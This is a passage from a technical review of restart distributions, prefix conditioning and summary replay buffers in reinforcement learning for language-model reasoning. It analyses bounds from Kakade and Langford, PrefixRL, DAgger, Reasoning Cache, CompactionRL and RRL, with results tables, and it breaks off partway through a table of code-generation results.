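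That last condition is much stricter than Kakade and Langford's, whose ratio involves only the optimal policy. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) argues that Kakade and Langford's constant is better for this reason. The difference comes from bootstrapping. Value iteration passes errors between states under a series of intermediate policies, so the data has to cover the states those policies might reach. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári later relaxed the condition by using the expectation of a squared ratio in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*.

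Munos also used a simpler coefficient, the largest probability of moving to a state in one step divided by that state's probability under $\mu$. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) writes it as

$$C(\mu)=\max_{i,j,a}\frac{p_{ij}(a)}{\mu(j)}$$

with $p_{ij}(a)$ the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ under action $a$. It is small when transitions are very random. Because a language model's token fully determines its next state, the numerator is 1 and the coefficient is at least the number of texts the model could reach. A guarantee that depends on this number is useless for language models. Munos's averaged coefficient can stay small even when transitions are deterministic.

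### Twenty choices, one correct sequence

A simple example is a task of 20 choices between 0 and 1, where exactly one sequence earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns 0. A policy that flips a fair coin for each choice succeeds once in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ attempts on average. Even if learning from one success raises the probability of every correct choice from 50% to 55%, the policy still succeeds only about once in 156,000 attempts.

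Now suppose a buffer holds the correct sequence, and training gives the policy the first 19 choices as a prefix. Half of its attempts succeed. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure, and a group of four attempts has an 87.5% chance of containing both. Once the policy has learned the last choice, training gives it only the first 18, and it again succeeds about half the time. As training works backward, the first success at each stage takes two attempts on average, or 40 in all. If each choice took 100 attempts to learn reliably, the total would still be only 2,000.

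The prefix length doesn't need to follow a strict schedule. If training picks it at random from 0 to 19, the untrained policy succeeds in about one attempt in 20.

The mismatch ratio measures the same thing. A perfect policy passes through 20 decision states, one for each correct prefix of length 0 to 19, and spends a twentieth of its time in each. The table ignores discounting.

| States used in training | Share of training at the correct 19-choice prefix | Mismatch ratio |
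|---|---|---|
| Correct prefixes, all equally often | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| All 1,048,575 unfinished sequences, equally often | 1 in 1,048,575 | about 52,000 |
| States reached by coin-flipping from the start | 1 in 10,485,760 | 524,288 |

Covering every possible state uniformly improves on coin-flipping by a factor of ten but is still impractical. Nearly all the improvement comes from training on the states that a good policy visits. In a domain as large as text, a buffer that is merely diverse would resemble the uniform case in the second row.

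If the coin-flipping policy found the correct sequence stored in the buffer, it took about a million attempts to do so. The buffer therefore saves attempts only on successes after the first.

### What the PrefixRL theorems prove

Setlur and colleagues prove three results about this kind of learning. Their method, PrefixRL, trains the model both on each problem alone and on the problem followed by prefixes of a stored correct response, and maximizes the total success rate. They assume that every stored response is correct and that the model can represent an optimal policy $\nu$ that reproduces each stored response with probability 1.

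Under these assumptions, any policy that maximizes the combined objective also maximizes success on the problems alone (Theorem 3.2). Because $\nu$ succeeds every time, with or without a prefix, the highest achievable score is success on every item. Any policy that reaches this score must therefore succeed on every item, including the problems without a prefix.

The assumption about $\nu$ therefore does most of the work, and a real model is unlikely to satisfy it exactly. Suppose that no available policy is perfect and that the choice is between these two:

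| Policy | Success on bare problems | Success on prefixed problems | Total with three prefixed versions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 2.3 |

A scores higher on the combined objective, although B is better at the original task. Kakade and Langford described this problem for restricted classes. If a model could choose its behavior in each state independently, extra starting states would never create this conflict. It arises because a network uses one set of weights for all states.

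The theorem also covers only the end point of training. Setlur and colleagues point out that the combined objective has different gradients from the original, so training runs on the two objectives can produce different policies if they stop early, even when the assumption holds.

Theorem 3.3 addresses speed. It bounds how far the trained policy $\bar\pi_T$ falls short of the best one:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi_T)\ \le\ O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\right)$$

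$J$ is the success rate on bare problems, $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ is the number of fresh completions per update, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term, the optimization error, depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_0)$, which measures how improbable the stored responses are under the starting model $\pi_0$. The second term is the error of the critic, a separate function, chosen from a set of $|\mathcal F|$ candidates, that estimates the chance of success from each state. No mismatch ratio multiplies this term, because the critic trains on the states that $\nu$ visits, and those are the states where it must be accurate for the proof to hold.

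The bound is weaker than it looks because its KL term can be much larger than Setlur and colleagues suggest. They say the term grows only like $\log R$ if the stored responses came from sampling $\pi_0$ up to $R$ times per problem, but that holds for a policy that produces all the correct responses in the same proportions as $\pi_0$. Because $\nu$ reproduces one particular response, their appendix defines the term as the average of $-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the stored responses. For a 1,000-token response whose tokens each had a probability of one half, that is 693, even if the model solves the problem once in a thousand tries and $\log R$ is around 7. In the 20-choice task, both values are 13.9 because there is only one correct response.

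The proof also appears to omit a factor of $H$, the length of the response. It sets the difference between two policies' success rates equal to the average of the advantages over the positions in the response, but the correct identity uses their sum. In the 20-choice task, a perfect policy's success rate exceeds that of coin-flipping by almost exactly 1. Measured against coin-flipping, the correct last choice has an advantage of 1/2, the one before it has an advantage of 1/4, and so on. These advantages add up to that difference, but their average is about 1/20. Restoring the factor multiplies the critic's error by $H$, and Setlur and colleagues' claim to need fewer samples by a factor of the context length then no longer follows from the bound.

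Proposition 3.4 still holds after this correction because it concerns an exponential gap. According to the proposition, for some task and some starting model, PrefixRL's success rate exceeds that of standard training by at least $1-TN\,e^{-H}$. The proof uses a hidden binary string like the one above. With $TN$ attempts in total, standard training has at most a $TN/2^H$ chance of ever receiving a reward, which is below 1% for $H=20$ choices and $TN=10{,}000$ attempts.

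The proposition compares a learner that has the answer in its buffer with one that does not. A third learner that simply copied the stored string would solve this task immediately. The proposition therefore shows how valuable a stored success can be, but gives no reason to use it as a condition rather than as a target. The reasons for that preference are practical and concern unstable training.

The algorithm in the proofs also differs from the one in the experiments. The proofs assume an algorithm that draws fresh prefixes of every length, fits a critic, and updates the policy in each state separately, whereas Setlur and colleagues' training run uses a few fixed prefixes per problem and no critic. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain why training only on prefixed problems improves performance on problems without prefixes, which is one of their main findings.

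### What resets buy in general

In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences between responses supplies the score. Their method picks a stored response, which need not be correct, cuts it at a random point, and lets the current model continue from there.

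Their Theorem 5.7 compares the trained policy with any policy $\pi^*$ that the stored data covers, whether or not it is optimal. The shortfall is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{C_{\mathsf{TR}}}+\sqrt{C_{\mathsf{SFT}}}\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{reward}}+2H\sqrt{C_{\mathsf{ST}}}\,\epsilon_{\text{value}}+\text{optimization error}$$

$C_{\mathsf{TR}}$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a whole response under $\pi^*$ and under the model that generated the data, and $C_{\mathsf{ST}}$ is the same ratio for single states and actions. These two ratios multiply the errors of the reward model and of the value estimates. $C_{\mathsf{SFT}}$ accounts for the trained policy drifting away from the data into text where the reward model may be wrong. It grows with more updates, so Chang and colleagues add a penalty for drifting. This bound includes the factor $H$ that goes missing in PrefixRL's proof.

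They tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 62.3% for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. Varying the share of episodes that began from a reset gave these results in single runs:

| Share of resets | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60.7% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.5% |

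The method also had a higher win rate on news articles, which neither model had trained on (12.0% against 8.5%). It reset to partial summaries written by people, whereas the theorem assumes data from the starting model. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing good human text rather than from wider coverage.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies agents that can return to any state they have already seen. Such an agent can learn efficiently when coverability is low, provided only that its function class includes the optimal value function. Coverability is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy visits a state and action and their probability under a single training distribution, chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. Earlier algorithms without resets needed much stronger assumptions. Resets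 help because the agent can return to the same state and action many times and average over the random next states, which gives an accurate estimate of the Bellman backup.

Little of this helps a model that writes text. The current text and the chosen token fully determine its next state, so there is nothing to average. Coverability is also very unfavorable, at over a million in the 20-choice task, because for each possible sequence some policy produces it every time. The theorem better fits an agent that calls outside tools, whose replies can vary. Mhammedi and colleagues also identify a problem for every buffer designer, which is that an agent has to explore to discover which states are worth revisiting but can't explore efficiently until it knows which ones they are.

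A good restart distribution is not always enough for efficient learning, even when the learner is given one. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, examine Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, an older algorithm that learns the last step first and works backward, as in the 20-choice example. It needs only a polynomial number of samples if the restart distribution covers the states that the available policies visit and the policy class is complete. A class is complete if, for every policy in it, it also contains the policy that makes the best choice at a given step when the original policy takes over afterward.

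Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this algorithm and conservative policy iteration can both fail without completeness, even if the policy class contains an optimal policy. If the class is not guaranteed to contain one, no algorithm can reliably find the best policy in it with a reasonable number of samples, however well the restarts cover the states. Setlur and colleagues avoid these results by assuming a critic that can represent the values of every policy in the class and by updating each state separately. Whether a large language model comes close enough to meeting such assumptions is an empirical question.

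### The case for training on the learner's own states

Work on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, seems to give the opposite advice. The simplest method trains only on states that the expert visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in those states can incur an extra cost of up to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has had no training and may keep making mistakes until the end. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 10 mistakes.

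If the learner instead has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, the extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward. When recovery is easy and $u$ is 1, the bound in the same example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.1. When one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Many reasoning problems may lie between these cases, since a model can notice an error and go back.

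To obtain such a learner, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the current policy, collects the expert's action for every state the policy visited, adds these examples to the earlier ones, and retrains on all of them. The process repeats because the new policy visits different states.

The disagreement with Kakade and Langford is smaller than it seems. Both analyses rest on the same identity, which one can write in two ways:

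$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi^*}\big[A_\pi(s_t,a^*_t)\big]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[V_{\pi^*}(s_t)-Q_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first form averages over the optimal policy's states and uses the learner's advantages, which reinforcement learning can measure by letting the learner finish the episode. The second averages over the learner's states and uses the expert's values, which an expert can supply. Different states matter in the two settings because different information is available. In both, the training data must include the states that the relevant policy will visit at test time.

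PrefixRL starts the model from a state that a successful response passed through, then trains it on the states its own continuation reaches. A run that used only long prefixes would never train the model to begin a response, and Ross and colleagues' guarantee would not apply to it.

DAgger's guarantee differs from the coverage argument in how it treats additional states. It includes a term for the lowest average error that any available policy can achieve on all the states collected so far. A flexible policy can fit irrelevant states without becoming less accurate on the others, but each irrelevant state can make a limited policy worse on the states that matter. Ross and colleagues remark that early policies may visit states that stop mattering as the policy improves, and they let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds to reduce this. They still keep every old state, and in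 their experiments the version that let the expert choose actions only in the first round often worked best.

DAgger's dataset works like a replay buffer of states. Its old examples remain valid because the expert's correct action in a state doesn't change when the learner does. Irrelevant states also loosen Kakade and Langford's bound, because spreading the same training over ten times as many states can multiply the mismatch ratio by ten. In both analyses, training on a broader set of states is worthwhile only when nobody knows exactly which states will matter.

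### Conditioning on summaries that may be wrong

None of these theorems covers training a model on stored summaries of its own reasoning, the practice that Wu and colleagues defend. Theorem 3.2 requires the stored text to be the beginning of a correct response that an optimal policy would write. A summary is not such a beginning, and it may contain a wrong answer.

Kakade and Langford's bound allows restarts from any state, including one that contains a misleading summary. A policy that was optimal in every state would disregard misleading summaries, and training on them would do it no harm. The theory doesn't establish how much that training reduces performance on other problems for a model with limited capacity and a fixed training budget.

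If the model will also work from summaries at test time, Ross and colleagues' analysis supports training on the summaries that the current model would produce. But a buffer holds summaries from earlier versions. In principle the mismatch ratio measures how far the two differ, but computing it requires finding the worst case over every possible text, and there are far too many to check.

Test summaries from another model are an even harder case. If training gave such text no probability, the mismatch ratio is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. Any robustness the model then shows must come from generalization from the texts it has seen to those it hasn't, which the ratio doesn't account for.

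## Training on stored summaries of earlier reasoning

The case for training on a model's own summaries therefore rests on experiments, mainly those of Wu and colleagues. Their work addresses a problem caused by limiting the length of each rollout in reinforcement learning. A response that has no answer by the limit gets no reward, so the model learns to stop early. If it does continue past the limit at test time, it works from longer contexts than any it trained on and tends to repeat itself. Raising the limit takes much more compute because the compute used by attention grows with the square of the length. Their method, Reasoning Cache (RC), instead splits one long attempt into many short ones and connects them with summaries.

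### The decoding loop

In turn $t$, the model writes a reasoning trace $z_R^{(t)}$ and then a summary $z_S^{(t)}$:

$$z_R^{(t)} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid I_R,\, x,\, z_S^{(t-1)}\big)$$

$$z_S^{(t)} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid I_S,\, x,\, z_R^{(t)},\, z_S^{(t-1)}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $I_R$ and $I_S$ are fixed instructions for reasoning and for summarizing, and the starting summary $z_S^{(0)}$ is empty. The program discards each trace once the model has summarized it, so information from the first trace reaches the second only through the summary. The answer comes from the last trace.

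Wu and colleagues allow 16,000 tokens for a trace and 2,048 for a summary. Twelve turns therefore give the model 192,000 tokens of reasoning, although its context never holds much more than 20,000. In the reasoning instructions, they warn the model that the previous attempt may be wrong and suggest checking it, proving the result differently, trying another strategy, or continuing from where it stopped. In the summarizing instructions, they ask for at most two paragraphs, forbid new reasoning, and tell the model to keep any important information from the old summary, so a finding from the first turn can survive to the twelfth.

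### Why a summary helps

RC improves some models without any training. Wu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using the November 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition that took place after the model's release. Accuracy rose from 39.8% with one ordinary response to 56.7% after twelve turns. A related 30-billion-parameter model gained 12 points. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to a "summarization–generation asymmetry", meaning that a model is more likely to reach a correct answer from a summary of an earlier attempt than from the problem alone.

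Extra computation does not explain the whole gain. When the 4B model was given its entire previous trace instead of a summary, it reached only 50.0% when told to refine the trace and 46.7% when told to verify it. On another benchmark, a majority vote over 16 separate responses was clearly worse than 16 turns of RC with the same number of tokens.

Wu and colleagues suggest that summarizing helps because it keeps the context within the lengths the model knows from training and because it removes distracting text. Their comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. *ReSum*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence that summarizing helps even when the old text remains. They cut off incorrect responses at various points and had the model continue each one 100 times, with and without an inserted phrase such as "In summary". The phrase raised accuracy by up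 to 30%, even though the faulty reasoning was still in the context.

A summary can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the task is to find the side length of the second of two squares in a geometry problem. The summary records that every case examined gave a square of size zero, then gives $\sqrt{2}$ as a guess because similar problems have answers like that. The next trace uses the same coordinates and at first repeats an error in the position of one corner. Recalculating the corner then exposes the mistake and leads to the correct answer, $\sqrt{3}-1$.

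Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify how summaries were used in the traces. Verification was the most common strategy, followed by trying a different approach. The summary was ignored in very few traces.

Accuracy with RC was lower when summaries were very short and peaked when they were two paragraphs or longer. Halving the trace limit to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half the traces were cut short and accuracy fell substantially. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version specialized for long reasoning, gained less from RC because it sometimes failed to use summaries and left key details out of the ones it wrote.

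### The training objective

Training is meant to make the model better at reasoning from summaries. For each problem, the current model runs three turns of RC and so produces three summaries. The training code picks two of them at random, and the model writes eight fresh rollouts from each, with up to 16,000 tokens per rollout. A program checks the answers, and GRPO compares the eight rollouts that share a summary. The objective is

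$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\ t\sim U[1,3]}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,z_S^{(t)})}\big[r(y,z')\big]\Big]$$

where $y$ is the known answer and $r$ is the reward for the rollout $z'$. The summary $z_S^{(t)}$ is a condition, and the traces that led to it receive no gradient either. A rollout gets a positive advantage only by making better use of the same summary than the other seven did.

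This formula conditions every trained rollout on a summary. Wu and colleagues say that their first stage of training also includes the opening turn, when there is no summary yet, so the formula leaves out part of the procedure.

Each problem requires three traces to produce the summaries and 16 to train on, or 19 in total. By Wu and colleagues' estimate of attention compute, ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts, each as long as twelve turns, would use as much compute as $8\times12^2=1{,}152$ such traces, about 60 times as many.

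Training has two stages. Stage I uses about 5,700 mathematics problems and no replay buffer. To select the problems, Wu and colleagues had the base model attempt each candidate 64 times and dropped those it solved at least 70% of the time. For Stage II, they turned on the buffer, removed problems that the improved model solved too often, and added about 500 that the base model had failed completely.

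### What the buffer stores and what it discards

During the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), training proceeds as before, except that the program saves every summary together with its problem. From the second epoch on, each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a problem and one of its stored summaries.
2. The current model runs three more turns of RC from that summary and writes three new ones.
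3. The new summaries replace the older ones for the same problem.
4. The model writes eight rollouts from each of two new summaries, and GRPO updates it on those rollouts.

In this procedure, the model first reasons from the stored summary and writes a new one. The trained rollouts then condition on the new summary, not the stored one, so old text influences the update only through what remains after at least one round of fresh reasoning and rewriting. This sequence comes from the caption to Wu and colleagues' diagram. In the main text, they write less precisely that training conditions on stored summaries "instead of generating fresh summaries", which could also describe a simpler design.

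The replacement rule also appears only in the caption, and the appendix on dataset construction covers how problems were chosen. The rule makes this buffer quite unlike the ones in the Q-learning experiments. The buffer holds three summaries for each of roughly 6,000 problems, about 18,000 in total, and never grows. A stored summary is about one epoch old when the program draws it, which is up to about 200 policy updates at Wu and colleagues' batch sizes. A buffer that accumulates data from every past policy would also contain much older data.

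That difference weakens the link to the 2019 study. Fu and colleagues attributed the breadth of replay data to the mixture of many policies, and replacement discards most of that mixture. The RC buffer mainly adds summaries from later turns. It may even reduce variety within a problem, because all three new summaries come from the one the program drew. If that summary contains a false claim and the next turns build on it, all three new summaries will contain the claim too, and the program deletes the alternatives.

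### How deep the summaries go

Each epoch can extend the chain of summaries by three turns, while no single rollout exceeds 16,000 tokens. The table shows the maximum depth.

| Epoch | Deepest starting summary | Deepest new summary | Reasoning behind it, in tokens | Turn of the deepest trained rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Turn 3 | 48,000 | 4 |
| 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | 96,000 | 7 |
| 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 9 | 144,000 | 10 |

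Most problems do not reach these maximums. If the program is equally likely to choose any of a problem's three stored summaries, only one problem in three starts the second epoch from turn 3, and one in nine reaches turn 9 in the third. The average depth of new summaries would be 2, 4 and 6 turns in the three epochs.

Wu and colleagues do not report how many epochs Stage II lasted, but the name of their released model ends in "step_120". If this counts Stage II batches of 64 problems, training used 7,680 problems in total. The Stage II set contains at most about 6,200, so Stage II would have lasted at least 1.2 epochs, and more if many problems had become too easy and dropped out. The first epoch only fills the buffer, so training may have drawn on stored summaries for as little as a fifth of Stage II.

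### Results on mathematics

Wu and colleagues call the trained model RCT-4B. The table gives its accuracy in percent, alongside that of models of the same size. IMO-AnswerBench consists of rewritten Olympiad problems with short answers. All methods that work in turns had 192,000 tokens for reasoning on AIME and HMMT and 256,000 on IMO-AnswerBench.

| Model and decoding | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
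|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one response | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Base model after GRPO, one response | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 |
| Polaris-4B, one response | 79.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one response | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to refine full traces | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Trained to verify full traces | 61.2 | 62.1 | 52.3 |
| Base model with RC | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| Base model after GRPO, with RC | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
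| RCT-4B with RC | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 |

RCT-4B scores highest on HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench but scores below both specialized reasoning models on AIME. HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench are the better tests because their problems appeared too late for the base model's developers to train on them. With 512,000 tokens, RCT-4B reaches about 70% on HMMT.

The fairest comparison is with the GRPO model using RC, which was trained for the same number of steps with the same two-stage curriculum, but with longer rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens. RCT-4B beats it by 8.9, 6.1 and 4.6 points on the three benchmarks. But the GRPO model, which never trained on summaries, itself beats the base model using RC by 6.6, 3.5 and 7.1 points. A good part of the improvement in reasoning from summaries therefore seems to come from getting better at mathematics in general.

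Wu and colleagues found that training also helped on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With RC and 256,000 tokens, the untrained model solved 20% of these problems at least once in 16 runs, and RCT-4B solved nearly 35%.

### How much the buffer contributed

Wu and colleagues use the buffer partly because it gives access to later turns with little compute, and their experiments bear more directly on this practical reason than on coverage. They add that later summaries may differ in kind from earlier ones. For example, a first summary might list possible approaches, while a sixth might give reasons for an answer already checked over several turns.

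They tested the buffer by running Stage II with and without it and measuring accuracy on AIME 2025:

| Training after Stage I | Gain at 16,000 tokens | Gain at 192,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II without the buffer | Not stated | About 4 points |
| Stage II with the buffer | 2.7 points | 9.4 points |

At 16,000 tokens, the model has one turn and no summary, so the 2.7 points reflect better problem-solving from scratch. The remaining 6.7 points of the gain appear only when the model takes more turns. This suggests that Stage II with the buffer made the model better at using summaries, as Wu and colleagues intended.

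The 9.4 points also include the effects of more training and a harder set of problems. Stage II without the buffer includes the same effects, so about 5 points are due to the buffer itself. That is a sizable share of RCT-4B's 8.9-point lead over the GRPO model on the same test. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 5 points are between one and two problems, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

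Even if the difference is real, it could have several causes. The buffer changes both the range and the depth of the summaries. Without it, Stage II trains no further than the fourth turn, while the test runs for twelve. The model may have needed practice on late summaries only because the test contains them. This would support training on the states the model will meet, as Ross and colleagues recommend, but would be little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar ones.

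The buffer can also make the curriculum harder or easier without changing the list of problems. The first successes on a hard problem might come after three turns of partial progress, while all eight rollouts on an easier one might succeed by the sixth turn. Wu and colleagues do not report how often groups contained both successes and failures under either version.

They also did not measure coverage or distribution shift. They gave no figure for how varied the summaries were, and they did not compare the two Stage II models on summaries from a different source. They varied the level of detail in the summaries only for the untrained base model. Their later tests on science questions and with other ways of organizing test-time reasoning included RCT-4B but no version of it trained without the buffer.

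One control would reach the same depth without storing anything. To train at the twelfth turn, the model could generate eleven fresh turns and then its 16 rollouts, or 27 traces per problem instead of 19. This is only 42% more text, but it would take about three times as long because turns must run one after another. If that model matched RCT-4B, depth would explain the gain. A second control could add breadth without depth by keeping first-turn summaries from many earlier versions of the model.

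In Stage I, Wu and colleagues varied the number of fresh turns and found that three worked best and four worst, with two in between. They believe that spreading training over four turns left too little for the early ones. The buffer could cause the same problem, since from the second epoch on every chain starts from a stored summary and the model no longer practices the opening turn. However, the 2.7-point gain at 16,000 tokens suggests that the model's performance on that turn did not suffer.

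### The same method on proofs

A second project, *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), used RC to train a 4B model to write mathematical Olympiad proofs. Another language model graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a list of criteria. Qu and colleagues used three turns of RC during training and describe no summary buffer, so their results are evidence about training on fresh summaries.

In a single turn, the RC-trained model performed about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did better in every later turn, and its lead was largest within the first three turns, the number used in training. This fits the idea that a model benefits most at the depths where it has practiced, which would also help explain the buffer's effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects differ in base model, task and rewards.

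The gains from extra turns were uneven. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad proof problems, the final model's average grade rose from 40% with one turn to 44% with three, using two and a half times as many tokens. On a second set, ProofBench, it scored 40.0% with three turns, 42.4% with five and 54.0% with seven. But Qu and colleagues' main results list 44.9% for a single turn, so the first few extra turns did not help on that set.

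To save time, Qu and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to write the summaries during training. At test time, the trained model wrote its own summaries and improved on IMO-ProofBench despite the change in source. The researchers did not train a second version on the model's own summaries, so the size of any loss from this mismatch is unknown.

### Limits of the RC objective

Each training rollout is rewarded only for its own correctness. A trace that rules out three tempting approaches but reaches no answer gets no reward, even if it would enable the next turn to succeed. Wu and colleagues argue that this is acceptable when every turn makes steady progress, because work toward the current answer then also helps later turns. They acknowledge that the hardest problems may need early turns that only explore.

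They also expect RC to do poorly on problems that require searching through many possibilities, though they did not test this. A summary of a conceptual argument can be brief, but a summary of a search has to list what the model has tried. In the blackboard problem with the squares, the summary mentions extensive trials and one valid combination but doesn't list the combinations that failed, so the next turn has no record of which ones remain.

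The third limit is that RC trains the model to use summaries but not to write them. Wu and colleagues tried to train both. They rewarded each summary with the fraction of later traces that reached the correct answer from it:

$$R\big(z_S^{(t)}\big)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(y,\,z_{R,k}^{(t+1)}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of traces written from the summary. A model trained only on this reward did no better than the base model. A model trained on this reward and the usual objective together did better than the base model but worse than one trained on the usual objective alone.

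Wu and colleagues blame the reward, because an accurate summary gets zero reward if the problem is too hard to solve in the next turn. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose two equally good summaries each lead to a correct answer 10% of the time, and the model writes eight traces from each. The summaries will receive different scores about 65% of the time, and an update that compares them will then favor one for no good reason.

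### Training the summaries as well

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in training summaries, although for a different kind of task. Its agents write and run code, and the record of commands and outputs eventually fills the context. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the agent writes a summary and continues from that summary plus its two most recent turns. This can happen up to three times per task. Every token the agent writes, including the summary, then receives gradient based on whether the agent completed the task.

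Li and colleagues also trained a version that masks the summaries, so the model only conditions on them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. All the agents could summarize at test time.

| Training | SWE-bench, 30B model | Terminal-Bench, 30B model | SWE-bench, 106B model | Terminal-Bench, 106B model |
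|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Summaries as conditions | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Summaries also as targets | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from practice at working from summaries. Training the summaries added 1.5 and 1.9 points, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between test runs. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all the improvement came from training the summaries.

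One likely reason for the difference from Wu and colleagues' result is how Li and colleagues calculate advantages. They train a critic to predict the final reward from the current context, so a good summary on a hard task gets a positive advantage if it leads to a better result than the critic predicted. They also tried training summaries using comparisons within a group, as GRPO does. With the 106B model, this raised the SWE-bench score by 2.0 points and left the Terminal-Bench score unchanged, while CompactionRL raised them by 6.6 and 4.9 points.

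Coding agents may also have more to gain from better summaries, since losing one file path or error message can ruin the remaining work. When Li and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, its SWE-bench score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Summaries grew longer and more detailed when training included them and shorter when it did not.

Wang and colleagues also train summaries, but within a single mathematics response, and report an average gain of about 4 points over GRPO. Neither they nor Li and colleagues keep summaries for later epochs. CompactionRL trains on each summary soon after the agent writes it, using a clipped importance ratio to limit the effect of any updates in between.

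Combining this kind of training with a buffer like RC's would turn a stored summary into a target if the loss included its tokens. For a summary $s$ of a trace $z_R$, written when the previous summary was $s'$, the gradient would contain

$$A(s)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(s_i \mid I_S,\, x,\, z_R,\, s',\, s_{<i}\big)$$

The current model might give these tokens a much lower probability than the version that wrote them, which is the usual problem with old targets. The program would also have to keep the long trace $z_R$, which RC throws away. The advantage $A(s)$ would also be out of date, because it measures how well an earlier model reasoned from the summary, and the current model may need different information.

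A combined method could avoid these problems by giving the model a stored summary only as input and training it only on the new summaries it then writes.

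## Training from stored partial solutions

A prefix keeps the original text of the model's earlier reasoning, which a summary would replace, and lets the model continue from a point inside it. Restarting from prefixes is the closest counterpart, for a language model, to the restart distribution that Kakade and Langford recommended. Researchers have also restarted models from complete programs and from saved positions in games. In all these experiments, the model is given the stored material as context and is not trained to reproduce it.

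### Returning to promising early attempts

Ordinary training may teach a model to abandon good ideas too soon. Suppose that, early in training, a model chooses the right algorithm for a programming problem but makes a mistake in the last loop. The program fails its tests, so the update lowers the probability of the whole response, including the choice of algorithm. By the time the model can write the loop correctly, it rarely tries that algorithm. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* and propose a buffer to counter it.

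Their method, RRL, relies on the critic that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm they build on, already trains. They call it a value model. RRL works as follows:

1. When the model answers a problem from scratch, the value model scores every intermediate state of the response, and the program stores the state with the highest score. If the response is wrong, the program also stores the highest-scoring state from a reference solution in the dataset.
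2. At each step, the program decides at random whether to start from the bare problem or from a stored state. The probability of using a stored state rises during the first epoch and then stays fixed. Of the settings up to 0.5 that Dou and colleagues tried, 0.4 worked best.
3. The current model continues from the stored state, and the loss masks the stored tokens.
4. If the continuation succeeds, the program deletes the state. The buffer holds at most five states per problem and favors those it has tried least.

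The program begins storing states only once the value model's loss has settled, because its early estimates are unreliable.

Dou and colleagues tested RRL on APPS+, a set of programming problems, with a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model. They compared RRL with plain PPO and with PPOCoder and RLTF, two earlier methods that train on feedback from running the code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

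| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| PPOCoder | 54.4 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 32.1 |
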